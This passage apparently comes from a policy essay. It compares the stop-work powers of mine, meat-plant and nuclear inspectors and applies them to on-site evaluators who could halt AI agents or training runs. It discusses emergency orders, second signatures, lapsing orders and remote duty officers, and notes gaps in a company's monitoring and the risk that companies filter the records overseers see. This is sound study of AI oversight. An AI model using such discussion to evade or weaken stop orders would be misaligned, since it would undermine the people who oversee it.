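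- The inspector in charge of the plant can withhold the government's mark of inspection, either from the output of one process or from everything the plant makes.
- Only the district office or someone above it can suspend inspection. This stops production, because a plant cannot legally apply the mark without an inspector.

The last two steps normally require written notice, and the company gets three business days to respond. FSIS can skip the notice in listed situations, most of which involve an imminent threat to public health. The government's July 2026 online text of the regulation behind the manual, eCFR's *Rules of Practice* (1999), still defined the inspector's basic power to stop a line.

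Unlike mine inspectors, meat inspectors can step in when conditions such as dim light prevent them from telling whether a product is safe. This rule makes sense in a meat plant because the product needs a mark of inspection before anyone can sell it, and better lighting solves the problem. Most AI models need no such mark, and an inspector in a data center can never see anything relevant, so a similar rule could shut down every site.

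Mine inspectors can issue orders themselves, but at nuclear plants formal orders come from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) rather than its resident inspectors. If resident inspectors see an unsafe practice, the NRC requires them to tell plant staff immediately and make every reasonable attempt to prevent it. They may not let it continue just to collect evidence for a penalty.

A company can normally challenge an order from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) before it takes effect. But NRC's rule (eCFR) lets the agency make an order effective immediately if public health, safety or interest requires it or the violation was willful. NRC's *Hearings on Challenges to the Immediate Effectiveness of Orders* (2015) shows that the company can then challenge the order's immediate effect separately from the order itself. A mine operator, by contrast, cannot get temporary relief from an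 imminent danger order.

| | MSHA inspector | Meat inspector | Nuclear resident inspector |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the person on site does about an urgent danger | Orders everyone out of the area | Stops the line, equipment or product | Warns plant staff and tries to prevent the unsafe act |
| Who can halt the whole site | The inspector | The inspector in charge, by withholding the mark; the district office, by suspending inspection | The NRC |
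| Whether the company gets a say first | No | Not for stopping a line; usually for the larger steps | Usually, unless the order takes effect at once |

Resident inspectors at nuclear plants rely on plant staff to respond to their warnings. Massey Energy received hundreds of citations at Upper Big Branch and kept breaking the same rules, so a warning is a weak substitute for an order at such a company. Evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI now work much like resident inspectors, except that no agency can follow up their warnings with an order.

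The meat inspectors' arrangement looks like the better model for AI because it lets the person on site stop work but requires someone more senior to order a larger stop. Under section 107(a), by contrast, one inspector can close anything from the top of a truck to an entire mine.

### Ways to limit the power

One way to limit an evaluator's power is to list the acts she may order, such as cutting off an agent's access to outside systems or pausing one training run. Most mistaken orders would then do little harm. In 1952 Congress listed dangers instead, confining withdrawal orders to a few kinds of disaster, and the list left out most of the things that inspectors now write orders for. A list of permitted orders is safer, because the same order can deal with a danger that nobody had predicted. It would still need updating as companies change how they run their models.

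Requiring a second signature adds little protection if the second person relies on the first one's evidence and method. In Island Creek's case, two inspectors closed the mine a week apart after the same kind of test at the same walls, and the Commission upheld the decision to vacate both orders.

A second reading can rule out a faulty instrument. FMSHRC (2015) describes how an inspector at an Alabama mine had two other people test a roof cavity with their own methane detectors before he issued an order. All three found more than 5% methane. The later dispute was about what might ignite the gas, which more readings could not have settled. For an AI company, a more useful second signer would be someone with different expertise, such as a security engineer who can check whether a system is real or simulated. Even that check should come after the order if patients are at risk in the meantime.

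An order could also lapse unless a senior official confirms it. With a four-hour limit, a mistaken stop of the 100,000-chip cluster would cost at most $3.4 million at the rental price. This would partly answer Pell's objection in *Old Ben* that, once the emergency is over, the government should have to justify what one person decided alone.

The drawback is that the system restarts if the official does nothing, whether because he is asleep, undecided or under pressure from the company. Under mining law, by contrast, an order stays in force until someone acts to end it. Letting an unconfirmed order lapse is reasonable for an expensive halt to training, provided several officials can give the confirmation. It is a poor rule for an agent that was changing infusion pumps, because keeping that one agent switched off costs the company almost nothing.

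Those officials could work remotely. A duty officer on call at the agency could cover several companies overnight, and would have less chance to grow close to any company's staff than an inspector based on site. The NRC manual gives preference to on-site inspections as the most effective kind, which is clearly right for a reactor or a mine. But much of the evidence about an AI agent is a computer record, which a duty officer can read from anywhere.

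The duty officer would lack the context that an evaluator has on site. METR found the gaps in Anthropic's monitoring by working inside the company. So the officer could not replace the on-site evaluator, but he could confirm her small stops within hours and decide on larger ones that can wait for a phone call. If the company controls which records reach him, he will be no better placed than an inspector at Upper Big Branch who saw only the section that the crew had just cleaned up.
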